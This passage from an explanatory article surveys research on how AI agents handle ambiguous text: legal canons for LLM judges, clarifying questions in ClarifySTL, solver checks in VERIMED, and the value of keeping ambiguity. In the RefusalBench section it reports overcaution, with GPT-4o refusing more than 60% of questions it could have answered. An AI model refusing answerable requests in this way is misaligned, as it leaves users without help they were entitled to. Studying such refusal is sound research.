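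He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which here runs from 0 (all judges agree) to 1 (they split evenly). A 4–1 split scores 0.72 and a 3–2 split scores 0.97.

They took the five rules that caused the most disagreement and tested them on 5,000 conversations. Each time, they gave all five judges the same canon, chosen from a set of 12. One canon was to keep to a rule's literal wording, for example, and another was to follow its purpose. For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no canon. Many canons reduced disagreement over a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule about desiring solely humanity's benefit.

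Canons can also lead to opposite verdicts, as the literal and purpose canons did in some conversations. Without guidance, the judges usually leaned towards the broader, purpose-based reading, but on a few rules most of them leaned towards the literal one. A developer's choice of canon may therefore determine the verdict, and agreement among the judges wouldn't show that the rule's author wanted that verdict.

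In a second experiment, the researchers used models to reword the rules. One model simulated 12 interpreters by applying each rule under each of the 12 canons. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the procedure favoured the ones the interpreters agreed on. In one version, the researchers trained the smaller model with a reward that also discouraged large edits. The table gives the best rewording of each rule and the average disagreement on the 5,000 conversations, which the researchers had not used in the rewriting.

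| Original rule (shortened) | Rewritten rule (shortened) | Disagreement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture | Do not promote or condone torture | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy | Do not infringe anyone's privacy | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought | Include nothing that violates freedom of thought | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
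| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Some of this consistency probably arises because the revised rules require less. A cake recipe neither opposes nor condones torture, so the interpreters could easily disagree about whether it satisfies a rule to oppose torture but agree that it satisfies a rule not to condone it. Most of the seven people who reviewed these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet He and colleagues use the torture rule to illustrate a change in meaning, although their discussion swaps the original and revised wordings. They also acknowledge that a more consistent rule may not match what the rulemaker intended.

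An extraction guideline is a rule of the same kind. A developer can't reword the clinician's note, but can reword the guideline until models apply it consistently. For example, if adding the nearest-event guideline to the prompt raises the share of samples that follow Reading A from 70% to 95%, a majority of five samples will follow A 99.9% of the time.

### Finding the difference and asking about it

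When no rule covers a passage, the agent can ask someone who knows what it means. To ask a useful question, it has to work out exactly what is unclear. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this for engineering requirements. It translates each requirement into signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how quantities such as speed must behave over time.

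The agent deals with vagueness first. In one of the paper's examples, signal *x*₂ must decrease for "the next 30 seconds" if signal *x*₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds. A trained detector notices that the size of the decrease is missing, so the agent asks for it, and the user answers 0.5. A second detector then looks for ambiguity. If it finds any, the agent takes these steps:

1. It translates the requirement into several candidate formulas, with enough randomness for different readings to appear.
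2. It translates each formula back into plain language, always using the same words for the same symbols.
3. It compares these descriptions with one another and with the original sentence.
4. It asks the user about the point on which they differ.
5. It adds the answer to the requirement and runs the detector again.

Here the agent asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user replies that they begin when *x*₁ first exceeds 0.2. Unlike a round of self-review, each round of questions brings in new information.

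The agent can still lose that information in the final translation. The example sentence was clear by then, but the formula as printed follows neither of the user's answers. It requires *x*₂ to stay below 0.5 rather than fall by 0.5, and it covers the first 30 seconds of the run rather than the 30 seconds after *x*₁ exceeds 0.2.

Fang and colleagues tested ClarifySTL on two sets of requirements, DeepSTL and STL-DivEn. They measured the share of symbols in each reference formula that the system reproduced in the right place. ClarifySTL scored 67.1% on DeepSTL and 70.7% on STL-DivEn, compared with 52.8% and 57.2% for the best earlier system. Human evaluators judged between 92.8% and 98.4% of the formulas for ambiguous requirements to be correct, depending on the dataset and the type of ambiguity.

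Asking questions did not by itself consistently improve translation. Five general-purpose models followed the same two stages using ordinary prompts. All five scored about 4 to 6 points higher on DeepSTL than when they translated directly, but about 1 to 3 points lower on STL-DivEn. One likely reason is that they were poor at spotting ambiguity. On the study's own test set, they classified requirements as ambiguous or clear with 43% to 55% accuracy, compared with 72% for people without expertise and 93% for the trained detector. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, now have successors.

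Translating the formulas back into plain language made the questions much more accurate. When GPT-4o compared the plain descriptions, 94.6% of its questions identified the real ambiguity, compared with 67.1% when it compared the formulas directly and 45.6% when it wrote questions from the requirement alone. About three candidate formulas were enough, and adding more eventually made the questions worse. Given 50 clear requirements, each of the five models asked at most two unnecessary questions.

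The questions make extra work for the user, who went through an average of 3.7 rounds per requirement. Replacing either of the specialised question-writing steps with a generic prompt raised this to 6.0 or more. Ten specialists stood in for users, and three of them answered the questions about each defective requirement. Any two people's answers about the same requirement led to the same formula 87.2% of the time. An answer from someone who didn't write the text is partly another interpretation, so a question about a clinical note should go to the clinician who wrote it.

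### Why a round trip can miss an ambiguity

Translating a text into logic and back can also serve as a check, but it detects ambiguity only if the agent compares several translations. Hall and Eiers (2026) show the difference in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* with VERIMED, a system for medical-device requirements. VERIMED uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

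In the round-trip test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 64 requirements for a dialysis machine into formulas, the formulas back into English, and the English into new formulas. For all 64 requirements, the solver found no state of the machine that one formula allowed and the other ruled out. Of 144 requirements for a drug pump, 135 passed without repair and the other nine passed after one repair.

For the ambiguity test, the model independently translated each dialysis requirement into a formula five times, and the solver compared the formulas. The comparison flagged 12 of the same 64 requirements. For example, one requirement says the machine must keep dialysis fluid "within 33 to 40°C", and some of the model's formulas allowed exactly 33°C while others did not. The solver reports such a value as an example where two readings differ.

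A round trip misses these problems because it starts after the model has chosen a reading. If the model encodes the clinical note as Reading B, it will translate the formula as "The patient started the drug in March", and encoding that sentence produces the same formula. The note passes even if the nearest-event guideline supports Reading A.

VERIMED uses the solver's examples to have the model rewrite each flagged requirement until all its translations agree, then shows the result to a person. All 12 requirements reached agreement, but some rewrites made choices that the original text didn't support. One requirement told a pump to deliver anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The rewrite says "exactly the set rate" and drops the other option. (Hall and Eiers list 14 distinct formulas for the original, more than five samples should produce if each gives one formula, so the counts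 may include several formulas per sample.)

Another pair of requirements set an air limit of 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min", so both limits apply at exactly 200 mL/min. The rewrite puts 200 in the lower range, which is the stricter choice, but neither requirement shows that the manufacturer meant this. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they don't directly measure whether a formula matches the requirement's intent. A reviewer who sees only the rewrite may not notice that the model made a choice, so the reviewer also needs the original and the case on which the readings differed.

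Concrete cases can also help a model revise its answers. On 65 questions about what the machine must do, Claude's answers passed the solver's check 80.0% of the time when the feedback named the violated requirement, and 98.5% of the time when it also described a state in which the answer failed. The experiment treated the formal requirements as fixed, so it shows that specific objections can help but doesn't show how to choose between readings.

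For the clinical note, an extraction agent could compare the database entries from several samples without needing a solver. If some contain "March" and others are empty, it could ask, "Does 'in March' date the fall or the start of the drug?" It could ask the same question if it notices during revision that it has returned to an earlier reading.

### Declining to choose

If nobody can answer, the agent can record both readings or decline to pick one. It first has to recognise why it can't give a definite answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this by taking questions that models could answer from supplied documents and introducing faults into the questions or documents. The six kinds of fault included ambiguity, contradictions, missing information and false premises.

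Each kind of fault came in three strengths. The mildest left the question answerable, so refusing was too cautious. With the other two, the model had to refuse and choose the right reason from a list of codes. Four models all had to approve each item. A human expert then checked a sample and judged 93.1% of the single-document items and 88.3% of the multi-document items valid. The ambiguous items had the lowest pass rates, 88.3% and 83.3%, which suggests that ambiguity is hard to write even on purpose.

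The test covered more than 30 models. With one document, Claude 4 Sonnet did best, refusing with the right reason on 73.0% of the items that called for a refusal. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell to 36.1%. These scores combine all six kinds of fault and come from models that have since been replaced.

Models often labelled ambiguity as missing information. In a clinical database, "start date missing" would hide the mention of March just as an empty field would. RefusalBench asked models either to answer or to give a refusal code, so it doesn't test whether they can list the possible readings.

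GPT-4o was too cautious. It answered only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those it could have answered. Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 extra tokens for reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one point. A further stage of training on preferred responses had more effect, improving refusal accuracy at every size tested in one family of open models.

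### The case against forcing one reading

An agent that returns a single reading can do harm even when the reading is reasonable. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines "ambiguity collapse" as a model settling on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out the meaning. The argument excludes terms with one clearly correct sense, so it wouldn't apply to a clinical note where the January line settles the meaning.

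When a model settles on one reading, readers no longer see the alternatives or the borderline cases. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts". Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a yes or no about the Bible hides why it is a borderline case. An early choice can also become permanent. If a translator's model replaces a deliberately ambiguous phrase with a definite one and later editions copy it, readers may never learn that the original was ambiguous. Labels that a model assigns to unclear social-media posts can likewise become the "ground truth" for later research.

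People sometimes leave a text ambiguous on purpose. Diplomats may agree on a loosely worded clause because each state can accept its own reading of it. A translation that makes the clause precise could therefore reopen a dispute that the wording had settled.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also criticise the experiments with legal canons by He and colleagues for treating disagreement as noise. They argue that when judges disagree about "humanity's benefit" in 85% of conversations, the rule leaves them a moral choice on which reasonable people differ, and that making every model give the same verdict would hide that choice. He and colleagues partly accept the point, since they don't propose to eliminate all ambiguity and note that decision-makers sometimes value it.

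Users often need one answer. A dialysis machine, for example, has to apply a single air limit when the flow is exactly 200 mL/min, so it can't use a list of interpretations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues agree that models must often select one interpretation to be useful, and object only when doing so causes one of the harms they describe. Their argument is conceptual, with examples of how those harms could arise but no measurement of how common they are.

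The two positions are compatible if the agent acts on one reading and keeps a record of the others. The machine can use the stricter limit, with a note in its specification that someone chose it. The clinical note may need a single answer only because a database field accepts nothing but a date, and a developer can change that field.

### Matching the remedy to the passage

The remedies differ most in what they need from people and in how they handle a passage that the available information can't settle.

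| Remedy | Main cost | Need for a person | If context settles the reading | If a convention settles it | If nothing available settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Several drafts per passage | None, unless split votes go to a reviewer | Works if most samples use the context | Works if the prompt includes the convention | Returns the model's more frequent reading |
| Rules | Writing and testing the rule | Once, to set the rule | Can tell the model where to look | Best fit | Can set a default, but can't reveal what the writer meant |
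| Asking | Several drafts and a person's time | For every question | Works, but searching the record is cheaper | Works, and the answer can become a rule | Best fit if someone knows the answer |
| Recording both or declining | Extra work for whoever uses the output | Someone or something that can handle an open entry | Too cautious | Too cautious | Best fit if nobody can answer |

An agent can draw independent samples first and ask a question only when they disagree. How much disagreement should trigger a question depends on how many interruptions people will tolerate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clinical notes are ambiguous, and samples choose one reading 70% of the time and another 30%. The other 950 notes are clear, but 2% of samples misread them. If the agent draws five samples per note and asks whenever they aren't unanimous, it will ask about roughly 41 of the ambiguous notes and 91 of the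 clear ones. If it asks only after a 3–2 split, it will ask about roughly 22 ambiguous notes and 4 clear ones.

The stricter trigger avoids more than 100 questions, but it leaves 28 ambiguous notes with a reading that nobody has checked. Storing the vote count beside each entry would let a later reader find about 19 of those, which are 4–1 splits. In the other nine, all five samples agree, so the vote count would not show the ambiguity.
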